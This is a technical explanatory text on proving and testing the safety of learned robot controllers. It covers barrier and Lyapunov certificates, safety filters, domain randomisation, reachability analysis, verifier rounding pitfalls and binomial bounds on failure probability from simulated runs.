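A simulator moves in steps of length Δt, whereas the barrier condition is about continuous time. The paper proves that, after k steps with the filter on,

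h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k·h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt),

where q is the state of the reduced model and μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as linear over one step. The last term vanishes as Δt shrinks. The theorem covers the filtered loop on a model that obeys velocity commands, provided its state stays in a bounded region. But the method's aim is to switch the filter off after training and deploy the network alone, and the theorem does not apply to that loop.

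The evidence for the network alone is experimental. In a two-dimensional navigation task with 1,000 random test layouts, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision was:

| Method used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and modified reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Modified reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
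| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Training with the filter alone produced a worse network than ordinary training. While the filter corrects every unsafe command, collisions do not happen, and the reward does not distinguish a safe command from an unsafe one that the filter has corrected. Most of the benefit to the unfiltered network seems to come from the modified reward. Adding the filter gained only eight layouts in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. The gap widened when the tests included random disturbances to the velocity, with 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the modified reward alone.

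The paper also reports tests of trained networks on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without a filter. The robot slowed down or turned aside when an operator's command would have led it into an obstacle. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, on which it caught its feet when controlled by a conventionally trained network. The paper does not give a failure rate for these runs. In the simpler task, the success rate was 92.7%, so about one run in 14 was unsuccessful.

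A filter that looks one time step ahead can also miss delayed failures on legged robots. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, point out that a scuffed foot may cause a fall only several time steps later. They train a network to predict whether the robot will fall within a set number of time steps, and the filter uses its prediction. In their simulations of a four-legged robot, longer horizons caught more of these failures but made the predictor harder to train and sometimes too cautious. The filter is then also subject to the errors of another learned network.

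### Learning only among policies that are safe on the model

A designer can also prove safety before training starts, by letting the learning program choose only safe options. For the cart with a lag of 0.2 s and α = 1, the set d ≥ 0, v ≥ −3.62d is invariant. The same set is invariant for any α between 0 and 1, because a smaller α makes the cart brake harder at the edge of the set. A learning program could therefore change α within this range at any time, even at random, and a cart that started in the set would never hit the wall.

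*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* applies this idea to a simulated drone. The state z has 14 numbers, which describe how far the drone is from its planned path in position, velocity, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration, together with its heading and turning rate. The library holds 81 feedback controllers. Under controller i, z' equals A_i z plus a bounded term from the path. Each controller is stable on its own, but switching between stable controllers at the wrong moments can make the error grow.

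To rule this out, the paper looks for one quadratic function V(z) = zᵀPz that decreases under every controller. It requires positive definite matrices P and Q such that

A_iᵀP + PA_i ⪯ −Q for every i,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. V then acts as a measure of error that every controller reduces, apart from the bounded push from the path. The region V ≤ ρ is an ellipsoid. If ρ is large enough to absorb that push and small enough for the ellipsoid to fit inside the permitted errors, the drone never leaves the ellipsoid, whatever the order of the controllers. The learning program picks a controller every 0.1 s.

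None of the 700 simulated runs on the nominal model left the ellipsoid, even though some started close to its edge and some chose controllers at random. Learning reduced the average hover error only from 13.3 mm, with one fixed controller from the middle of the library, to 10.9 mm. Requiring the controllers to share a quadratic function excludes many that would be safe in practice, so there may be little left to learn.

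The paper also tested conditions that the proof excludes. For comparison it trained a program on a wider library, for which its method found no common function. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, then the percentage that reached the target on time:

| Condition | Fixed controller | Learned, certified library | Learned, wider library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
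| Wrong mass, inertia and actuator strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
| Mismatch, noise and delay, with 1.5 m/s wind | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

"Safe" here means staying above 15 cm, within 6 m sideways and under about 60 degrees of tilt. These limits are looser than the errors in the certificate.

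The certified library's better results under delay may be partly due to its less aggressive controllers. It varies its main settings by 20% either way, while the wider library goes up to 60% above the middle value, and faster controllers generally tolerate less delay. The fixed controller passed the same tests without any learning. At a delay of 100 ms, every policy became unsafe, including those from the certified library. The certificate doesn't show where between 60 and 100 ms the drone becomes unsafe, because it is based on a model without delay.

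### Training against many models at once

When the plant's parameters are not known exactly, the policy can be trained on many versions of the model. In domain randomisation, the training program draws masses, friction coefficients or motor strengths at random from chosen ranges for each simulation, and maximises the average reward. With a safety constraint, it also keeps the average cost over the models below the limit.

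Suppose the cart starts from rest 2 m from the wall and is set to stop 0.1 m short of it, and engineers know only that its lag τ is between 0.1 and 0.3 s. The cart hits the wall if ατ exceeds about 0.535. If training draws τ uniformly from that range and allows collisions in 5% of rollouts, it can produce a policy with α = 1.84, which crashes only carts with a lag above 0.29 s. But the real cart's lag is fixed, and if it is 0.295 s, the cart hits the wall on every run, even though the policy met the 5% limit in training.

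A robust formulation requires the cost to stay below the limit on every model in the set, not just on average. For the cart, this lowers α to about 1.78, and the result holds for any lag up to 0.3 s. It does not cover a lag of 0.4 s, with which the same policy would go about 9 cm past the wall. For a network with many uncertain parameters, training has to search for the worst model and the best policy together, and the model with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. Han and Feng (2026) write in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that domain randomisation offers no explicit safety guarantee and can make training unstable if the ranges are too wide, while worst-case methods often give overcautious policies. Their own method starts cautiously on the real system and takes more risk as it learns which environment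 it is in.

Domain randomisation can fail even when every model is close to the plant. As and colleagues construct a case with two actions, one of which is slightly more likely to lead to a state with both a reward and a cost. For example, this riskier action might lead there 55% of the time in every simulator and the other action 50%, with a limit of 55%. If the real probabilities are 60% and 55%, the trained policy picks the riskier action and breaks the limit on the real system, where only the other action is safe. Widening the randomisation ranges does not reliably fix the problem. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still violated the constraint on the test model.

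### SPiDR and the penalty on disagreement

SPiDR adds a safety margin to domain randomisation. It starts from a bound on the cost on the real system:

C_real(π) ≤ average C_sim(π) + (γL/(1 − γ))·(average one-step discrepancy).

The discrepancy is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit change in state. The factor γ/(1 − γ) accounts for errors adding up over the horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 99, so for L = 1 a discrepancy of 0.01 at each step can add almost 1 to the cost.

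Nobody can compute the discrepancy without data from the plant, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At each step, n randomised models predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR sums the variances of their predictions over the state's components, multiplies the sum by a weight w, and adds the result to the cost. Any constrained training algorithm can then use the new cost. In simulated tests on three robots, eight models were enough to keep the cost within the limit.

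On the cart, models with different lags disagree about the next velocity in proportion to the gap between the command u and the velocity v. A large α produces a large gap at the start, so penalising disagreement favours a gentler policy. But if the real floor slopes towards the wall and no simulator includes a slope, the models agree on a wrong prediction and the penalty does not reflect the error.

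The guarantee therefore rests on assumptions about the simulators. As and colleagues assume that at every state and action the real dynamics are within a distance ε of the mixture of randomised models, and that the models' predictions always have some minimum spread. They prove that, with high probability, the discrepancy is at most a constant times the disagreement, plus a term proportional to ε and terms that shrink as n grows. If w is large enough for the penalty to cover this bound, any policy that solves the penalised problem meets the cost limit on the real system. But ε depends on the real plant's dynamics, so it cannot be determined from simulation alone.

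In practice they chose w partly by testing on the robots. The procedure starts with a large value and lowers it until the measured cost comes close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the starting value is large enough, but an engineer has to judge from experience with the simulator's accuracy how large that is.

SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot, with ten. The car incurred a cost for leaving the arena and for hitting an obstacle, with the collision cost growing with the energy of the impact. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 for every step on which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. SPiDR kept the cost within the limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. It also did worse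 at the car's task, because the car often overshot its target.

Another baseline trained the car with a stricter limit and no disagreement penalty. This reduced the real cost, but not below the original limit, even when the stricter limit was zero. On the Go1, a further baseline, the robust method RAMU, followed the commands in only 12% of trials (standard error 4.8 points) and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU trained on a single nominal model with its default settings, and it might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation, according to As and colleagues.

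These results are encouraging, but they come from few trials. A robot that falls in one run out of ten on average has about a one-in-three chance of completing ten runs without a fall. The guarantee also applies to an expected discounted cost, so even if all its assumptions held, it would not bound the probability that a joint enters the forbidden range during a run.

### What training leaves to be checked

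SPiDR's theorem applies to a policy that solves the penalised problem. Training returns a network that only approximately solves it, as judged by a critic that may be wrong, and a different random seed returns a different network. A convergence theorem describes what the training procedure tends towards, and a low average cost describes how the policy did on the models in the training set, so neither certifies the particular weights an engineer would load onto a robot.

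The drone's library is an exception because its proof covers every possible sequence of choices on the nominal model. If a network sets the motor commands itself, the engineer still has to prove a safety property of the finished network or run new trials with its weights fixed.

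## Proving worst-case safety on the model

Once the policy's weights are fixed, the policy and the model form a closed loop, x' = f(x), whose rate of change depends only on its state. A worst-case proof must cover infinitely many trajectories, so simulations alone cannot complete it. Engineers instead look for a certificate function, which replaces the claim about whole trajectories with a few inequalities about individual states that a computer can check without solving the equations of motion.

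### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use a strict form of the barrier condition. For a function h that is positive on the safe side, it requires:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
- h'(x) > 0 at every state where h(x) = 0

Here h'(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) is the rate at which h changes along the trajectory through x.

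Suppose a trajectory runs from an initial state to an unsafe one. Then h goes continuously from a non-negative value to a negative one, so there is a last moment at which h = 0. Since h is negative after that moment, h' ≤ 0 there. But the third condition requires h' > 0 there, so no such trajectory exists. The same argument rules out reaching any state with h < 0, so the set h ≥ 0 is invariant.

The strict inequality matters. Suppose a cart drives at a wall at a constant 1 m/s, and an engineer chooses h = d³, where d is the distance to the wall. At the wall, h' = 3d²·d' = 0, so a cart that never brakes would satisfy a condition that required only h' ≥ 0 on the boundary.

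The other common condition, h' ≥ −αh, allows equality but has to hold throughout the region. Its proof multiplies h by a growing exponential:

(e^(αt)·h)' = e^(αt)·(h' + αh) ≥ 0, so h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)·h(0) ≥ 0.

In discrete time, where the next state is F(x), the matching condition is

h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x), with 0 < a ≤ 1.

Applying the condition k times gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − a)^k·h(x₀) ≥ 0. Checking only the boundary is not enough, because the state can jump over it in one step. The result also covers only the sampling instants, not the motion between them.

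A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and V' is negative everywhere except at the target (in discrete time, V(F(x)) < V(x)). If V' is only known to be zero or negative, the system stays near the target but may not converge to it. In both cases V never increases, so any set V ≤ c is invariant if the conditions hold throughout it. Dawson and colleagues point out that every Lyapunov function therefore gives a barrier function for each c.

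These barrier functions can be very cautious. Take the cart with a lag τ in its drive, commanded to stop a distance m short of the wall, and let e = d − m. The function V = αe² + τv² behaves like an energy. Since τv' = −αe − v,

V' = 2αev + 2τvv' = −2v² ≤ 0

for every positive α and τ. The set V ≤ c is an ellipse centred on the stopping point, and it stays clear of the wall if c ≤ αm². An ellipse extends equally far on both sides of its centre, so this certificate covers a cart released from rest only up to 2m from the wall. With m = 0.1 m that is 20 cm, although a cart with α = 1 and τ = 0.2 s is in fact safe from rest at any distance.

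A single function can also prove both that a controller stays safe and that it reaches its goal. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning that must reach a destination without breaking a speed limit. The certificate V is at most β on the initial states and higher than β on the unsafe ones. From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V falls by at least ε at each step. V therefore stays at or below β until the spacecraft reaches the goal, which keeps it out of the unsafe states. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot keep falling indefinitely, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. If V is never below 0, β is 1 and ε is 0.01, the spacecraft arrives after at most 100 steps.

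### The learner-verifier loop

Finding a certificate by hand is practical for a cart but rarely for a robot. If the dynamics, the policy and h are all polynomials, a program can search for an h whose conditions it can rewrite as sums of squares, which are never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, put this search inside the training of the policy. When the current policy has no certificate, their program computes the smallest relaxation of the conditions that would allow one. It then adjusts the policy to reduce that relaxation, and a relaxation of zero yields a certificate. The search slows as the number of states grows. Polynomials of degree eight need a matrix with 210 rows for six states and 1,820 rows for 12.

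A policy that is a neural network usually isn't a polynomial, so much recent work represents h by a second network and trains it in a loop:

1. Sample states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the region between them.
2. Train h, and often the policy with it, until no sampled state violates a condition. The loss is zero at a state that meets its conditions and grows with the size of the violation.
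3. Search the whole region for a counterexample, meaning a state that violates a condition.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 2.
5. If a verifier proves that no counterexample exists, stop.

Such networks can be small. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car drives at constant speed along a straight line, starting within 1 unit of it and required to stay within 5. The policy has one hidden layer of 5 neurons, and the barrier function has one hidden layer of 10. After training brings the loss on the samples to zero, a solver checks the conditions at all the other states.

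The loop may never end, because fixing one counterexample can create another. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an earlier stage, which estimates the set of states from which the controlled system converges and samples both inside and outside it. In tests on a pole balanced on a moving cart, no run with the counterexample loop alone gave a working controller. With the earlier stage alone, every run passed a test on simulated trajectories, but none passed a search for counterexamples. With both stages, every run produced a formally verified certificate.

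If the loop fails to produce a verified barrier function, the policy may still be safe. Zhao and colleagues cite theorems showing that, under moderate assumptions, a safe system has a barrier function. The network may be too small to represent that function, or the verifier may be too slow to confirm it.

Wang and colleagues observe that when verification begins only after the policy is finished, it is often hard to find any certificate, even after many rounds. Many of the best results come from policies trained together with their certificates, which makes the pair easier to verify. An engineer who receives a finished policy from ordinary reinforcement learning will probably find it harder to certify than those results suggest.

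Some methods use the verifier's calculation during training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) passes whole sets of states through the network and computes the loss from guaranteed bounds on the output. It also encloses the boundary h = 0 in small sets, which it recomputes as the network changes, and bounds h' on each one. A loss of zero then proves the certificate, so no separate verification is needed. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) also trains on guaranteed bounds but keeps a final verification. For a model of a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, this training made verification more than 11 times faster than with the counterexample loop.

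### Checking the inequalities at every state

The verifier has to show that some function c(x), such as h' + αh, is never negative anywhere in a region.

A satisfiability solver searches for a state at which c(x) < 0. The widely used solver dReal divides the region into boxes and discards each box in which interval arithmetic rules out a violation. If it discards them all, the condition holds. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats every appearance of a variable as independent. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1. A neural network uses each input many times, so the bounds widen quickly and the solver needs many small boxes.

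Linear bound propagation keeps track of these repeated inputs. For each neuron, the verifier draws one straight line below the activation function and one above it, over the neuron's input range. Combining these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of x that bound the network's output from below and above. A linear function takes its lowest value over a box at a corner, so the final check is quick. If the bounds are too loose to give a conclusive result, the verifier splits the box and repeats the process on each part. This is called branch and bound.

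The barrier condition also involves the gradient of h multiplied by the dynamics. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues extend the linear bounds to this product in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). On one benchmark with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their verifier took 1.7 s and dReal 635 s. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 s, while dReal timed out. It split regions mostly where h or the barrier condition was close to zero. The hardest benchmark needed about three million regions and 36 minutes.

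The grid method is the simplest to check by hand. Suppose c has a Lipschitz constant of 3, meaning that it changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, and the grid points are 0.01 apart. In each coordinate, every state is within 0.005 of some grid point, so c can differ from its value there by at most 3 × 0.005 = 0.015. If c is at least 0.015 at every grid point, it is non-negative everywhere. (This measures distance by the largest change in any one state. With ordinary straight-line distance and six states, the margin rises to about 0.037.)

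Checking a grid with 100 points per axis at a million checks a second takes a hundredth of a second for two state variables (10⁴ checks), about 12 days for six (10¹²), and more than 300 years for eight (10¹⁶).

A larger margin permits a coarser grid. If c is at least 0.1 everywhere, a spacing of 0.066 is enough, which means about 15 points per axis, or 11 million checks for six state variables. So a cautious policy can need far fewer checks than an aggressive one. The original cart rule v = −αd meets its barrier condition with equality, so c is zero everywhere and no grid is fine enough to verify it. If the cart instead aims to stop 0.1 m short and α is 1, c is 0.1 everywhere.

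Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combine Lipschitz constants with branch and bound. They build the networks so that the constant cannot exceed a chosen value. A Lyapunov function stays valid when multiplied by a small positive number, so one that exceeds this limit can be scaled down to meet it. Their verifier also uses bounds on higher derivatives. Halving the width of a box halves the error of a plain Lipschitz bound, but quarters it if the bound also uses the gradient at the centre.

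The table gives the time needed to verify that V decreases for the larger systems. In the listed tests by Wei and colleagues, two-layer networks represented V, and their condition also allowed for bounded disturbances.

| Study | Model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |
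| Li and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 58 hours, for the invariance of one set only |

The two studies used different networks, regions and conditions, so their times can't be used to rank the methods. In both, adding a few states lengthened the check from seconds or hours to hours or days. Checking the arm took 9.5 hours on a fast graphics card, and neither dReal nor the authors' own program on an ordinary processor finished within 12 hours. Limiting the Lipschitz constant to half its value cut the arm's time to 5.1 hours. But Wei and colleagues warn that with a fixed error tolerance, a much smaller constant only makes the check less precise relative to V.

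For a quadrotor with all 12 states, Li and colleagues did not obtain a formal proof. All of the more than one million trajectories they simulated converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the certificate's conditions.

A controller's structure can affect the difficulty of a proof more than the number of states does. The proof for the 14-state drone with 81 controllers needed only matrix inequalities, with no search over the state space, because the controllers were linear and shared one quadratic function. An ordinary policy network lacks this structure. Mandal and colleagues reduce the verifier's work by setting the certificate's value directly on the goal and unsafe sets, so that some conditions hold by construction, and by dividing a large problem among a sequence of certificates.

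### Propagating sets of states

Reachability analysis can prove safety over a fixed period without a certificate function. A program starts with the set of initial states and computes, for each time step, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. If these sets also cover the motion between steps and none contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step. The method suits problems with a short horizon, such as the five-second cruise-control benchmark.

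The program has to store each set in a simple shape, and exact reachable sets are rarely simple. It therefore encloses each one in a slightly larger set and continues from there. The cart shows how quickly this can go wrong. With α = 1, τ = 0.2 s and steps of 0.1 s, a discrete version of the closed loop is

d ← d + 0.1v, v ← 0.5v − 0.5d.

Suppose the cart starts at rest between 1.95 and 2.05 m from the wall, and the program stores one interval for the distance d and another for the velocity v. After 1.9 s the interval for d includes the wall. After 5 s it is 5.3 m wide, even though the cart's possible positions are by then within about 0.1 mm of one another. They converge because a cart that starts further away also approaches faster. The two intervals don't record this relationship, so they allow every distance to occur with every velocity.

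A zonotope preserves it. This is a set of the form

{c + Gβ : every entry of β is between −1 and 1},

where c is the centre and the columns of the matrix G are the directions in which the set extends. A linear step from x to Wx + b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, with no error. For the linear cart above, the computed set is exact at every step.

For each nonlinear layer of a neural network, the program replaces the activation function with a straight line and adds enough extra columns to G to cover the difference. The network's output is a set of possible commands, which the program passes through the dynamics, adding a further enclosure if the dynamics are nonlinear. The next step starts from this enlarged set. If the closed loop pulls trajectories together fast enough to offset the enlargement from the enclosures, the error stays bounded. Otherwise it can grow without limit. Zhao and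 colleagues give this error growth and the finite horizon as reasons to prefer barrier functions. A proof for all time is still possible if the reachable set at some step fits inside the initial set, because the same argument then repeats from there.

If the enclosure includes an unsafe state, the result doesn't show whether the model can reach that state, because it may be one of the extra states in the enclosure. The program can repeat the calculation with smaller steps or a smaller initial set, which takes more computing time.

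Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Mandal and colleagues mention among the methods for reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, usually asks whether any policy could keep the system safe. Let W(x, t) be the best achievable value of the lowest h between time t and a final time T. It satisfies

∂W/∂t + min(0, max_u ∇W·f(x, u)) = 0, with W(x, T) = h(x),

where the maximum is over all allowed commands u. Solving the equation backwards from T gives W at time 0, and the states with W ≥ 0 are exactly those from which some policy can stay safe until T.

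For a long horizon, a cart that can slow down by at most 2 m/s² can stop before a wall d metres away if its approach speed is at most √(4d), or about 2.8 m/s from 2 m away. No learned policy can do better, so this result is an upper limit on what a certificate could cover. Replacing the maximum in the equation with the policy's own command gives the safe states for that policy alone. For most systems, a program has to solve the equation on a grid, which again needs 10¹² values for six state variables with 100 points per axis. The grid solution is approximate, so a rigorous proof also needs a bound on its error.

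### What undecidability does and does not rule out

Many controlled machines are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A walking robot's equations change whenever a foot touches the ground, and a drone's closed loop changes whenever its program selects another controller. Whether a hybrid system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every such system. Even fairly simple hybrid systems can simulate a general-purpose computer, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

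This does not prevent a proof for a particular robot. The drone with 81 controllers is a hybrid system, and its certificate covers every possible sequence of switches. Some restricted classes, such as systems whose only continuous variables are clocks, have algorithms that always finish. For general systems, methods such as barrier functions and enclosures of reachable sets can be sound without being complete, meaning that every proof they return is correct but they sometimes return none. An engineer therefore can't infer from a failed search that the system is unsafe, or that a longer search would succeed.

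Checking a single property of a fixed network with piecewise-linear activations is decidable, but Mandal and colleagues note that it is NP-complete. Computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### When the proof is wrong about its own model

A certificate can be invalid even if the plant matches the model perfectly. The most common case is a network trained as a certificate but never verified. Wang and colleagues say that many neural certificates are only tested on samples, and Mandal and colleagues stress that such methods cannot give a rigorous guarantee. If a condition fails in a box that spans 1% of the range of each of six states, the box occupies 10⁻¹² of the region, and the chance that any of a million random samples lands in it is one in a million. A trajectory can still pass through the box, particularly if it lies near a state the policy steers towards.

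A certificate can also fail if the verifier checked its conditions in a region that the system can leave. For the lagged cart with α = 5 and no stopping distance, a verifier can confirm that V = 5d² + 0.2v² never increases in the box with d between 0 and 2 m and speeds up to 6 m/s. But a cart released from rest at 2 m still leaves the box through the wall at 3 m/s, so the box is not invariant even though the conditions hold throughout it.

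Li and colleagues require V to decrease wherever it lies between two values, c₁ and c₂. To avoid this mistake, they also require every trajectory that reaches the edge of the checked region with V ≤ c₂ to point inwards. Together these conditions make the parts of the region where V ≤ c₁ and where V ≤ c₂ invariant. Zhao and colleagues define safety differently, so that a trajectory which leaves the checked region before entering an unsafe state does not count as a violation. This is harmless in their car example, because the unsafe states surround the safe ones and the car cannot leave the region without crossing them. If the car could leave without crossing them, the definition would not count a later crash as a violation.

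A stability proof can also fail at the target itself. V' is zero there, so numerical verifiers usually leave out a small area around it. Li and colleagues examined two earlier methods that had not ensured the system would stay at the target once there. One published controller, for a mass pushed along a line, gave a command of 0.37 at the target instead of zero, so the mass would accelerate away from the point where, according to the theorem, it would settle.

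Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding in the controller is a further source of error. In 32-bit arithmetic each operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is usually negligible beside a margin of 0.015. Engineers often store the weights in 8 bits on small processors, which has a much larger effect. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding can change each by about 0.004, so a neuron with 64 inputs of size up to 1 could be off by 0.25. The proof would then apply to a different policy from the one on the machine. An engineer can verify the 8-bit network directly or increase the margin by a bound on the difference between the two policies.

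The verifier's arithmetic can be unsound too. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up keeps the bounds valid, but fast verifiers on graphics cards often use ordinary rounding. Rounding errors matter most when a proof depends on a very thin region. For the six-state quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified the decrease of V only where V lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 10⁻⁵, which is enough for invariance in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 0.2 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so this band would contain only about 670 of them, and the rounding errors of a whole network could span a noticeable part of it.

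Overflow and invalid operations can have a worse effect. When Wei and colleagues tried the verifier α,β-CROWN on their decrease conditions, most of the runs produced "not a number", and they reported those runs as failures. In standard floating-point arithmetic, "not a number" is never less than zero, so a carelessly written verifier that rejected a certificate only after finding a bound below zero would have accepted it.

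## Bounding the probability of failure from simulated trials

Li and colleagues simulated a million runs of a 12-state quadrotor. If the starting states are independent random draws, a million runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the controller fails from at most about three in a million starts drawn in the same way, though they cannot prove that it never fails.

To make such a claim, an engineer needs a policy with frozen weights, a simulator that draws starting states and disturbances at random, and a yes-or-no definition of failure for a complete run. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) treat the simulator as a random number generator that outputs 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The bound depends only on these numbers, so a robot hand with 20 joints needs no more runs than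 the cart.

### The zero-failure rule and the exact binomial bound

Let q be the policy's true probability of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that N of them are all clean is (1 − q)^N. For a policy with q above a limit ε, this chance is below (1 − ε)^N. The engineer picks N large enough to make that at most a small number β:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, so N ≥ ln(β)/ln(1 − ε).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − ε) is negative. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the right side is 298.07, so 299 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of runs.

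If k of the N runs fail, the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson (1934) replaces the rule. It is the largest q for which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least β:

q̄ = max{ q : Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i)·q^i·(1 − q)^(N−i) ≥ β }.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With k = 0 this gives the zero-failure rule again. The table lists the smallest N that supports each claim:

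| Failures seen | At most 1%, 95% confidence | At most 1%, 99.9% confidence | At most 0.01%, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 688 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 920 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,119 | 62,956 |

If none of 299 simulated runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 1%, and if one fails, it is about 1.6%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses a bound that adds a random number to the failure count. This bound is always tighter than the Clopper–Pearson bound, and noticeably so when there are few runs.

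In simulation these numbers are affordable. With 4,096 simulations running at once, as in *CBF-RL*, 29,956 runs take eight batches.

A bound on the probability of failure has the same five parts as any certificate, but the initial states and disturbances are probability distributions instead of sets. Suppose the cart starts at a uniformly random distance between 1 and 2 m from the wall, and the policy crashes from every start beyond 1.995 m. The policy fails in 0.5% of runs, so a certificate that bounds its failure probability at 1% is correct, even though the policy crashes every time someone places the cart at 1.999 m.

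### Failure probability and confidence

The limit ε is the highest failure rate allowed for the policy, so an ε of 1% allows a crash in one run out of 100. The test can also pass a bad policy by luck. If β is 5%, a policy worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing this way.

Lowering the bound ε on the failure probability takes many more runs than raising the confidence 1 − β. For small ε, the number of failure-free runs needed is roughly ln(1/β)/ε. Cutting β by a factor of 50, from 5% to 0.1%, takes 2.3 times as many runs, but cutting ε by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many. A report with 99.9% confidence may therefore still have a loose bound on the failure probability.

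Vincent and colleagues prove a limit on false acceptance, the chance that an unsafe policy passes. At 95% confidence that chance is at most 5%, but this does not mean that a policy which passed has a 95% chance of being safe. If a company tests 1,000 policies that all fail slightly more than 1% of the time, about 50 of them will pass with 299 clean runs, and all 50 certificates will be wrong.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) describe an acceptance test for policies bought from a vendor, which the buyer can query but not inspect. They trained policies with four algorithms on three simulated tasks and ran each policy 10,000 times per test condition. They accepted a policy if the upper bound on its failure probability, rather than its observed failure rate, was at most 5% at 90% confidence. Only two of the 12 policies passed in the simulator without added noise. One policy for a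 simulated car failed in 4.6% of its runs, but the test rejected it because its upper bound was 5.1%.

A run counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. Without the task condition, a policy could pass by ending every run immediately. One policy, trained to steer a simulated robot to a goal, exceeded the cost limit in only 2% of runs but failed overall in 7.8%. A run with many small violations still counts as safe if their costs add up to 100 or less.

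The binomial bound works well because each outcome is either 0 or 1. An expected-cost or expected-reward claim usually relies on a weaker tool such as Hoeffding's inequality. If every run's total lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − β the true average differs from the observed one, in the direction that matters, by at most

(b − a)·√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

One of the policies that passed, run with slight noise added to its actions, had an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs and a guaranteed lower bound of −278. The gap implies an assumed reward range of 20,000, so the bound was valid but uninformative.

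### Why the test runs must be new

The zero-failure rule assumes that every run has the same chance q of failing, whatever happened before. Suppose the cart crashes in three of 299 runs, and the engineer trains the policy on those three starting positions until it passes all 299. The runs no longer satisfy the assumption, because the policy was trained until these starts succeeded. A network could memorise 299 starts and crash from all others. The engineer has to freeze the new weights and draw new runs. The same holds after any other change to the policy, such as rounding its weights to 8 bits.

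Choosing the policy with the lowest bound on failure probability reduces confidence in that bound. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each tested on its own random runs. The bounds differ only by luck, so the lowest comes from the luckiest set of runs. They prove that if each of m bounds holds with probability 1 − β, the lowest holds with probability at least (1 − β)^m, and that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. With 20 policies at 95% each, the guaranteed confidence falls to 36%. To restore 95%, each policy needs 594 clean runs instead of 299. It takes fewer runs to choose the policy on one set of runs and then test only the winner on another.

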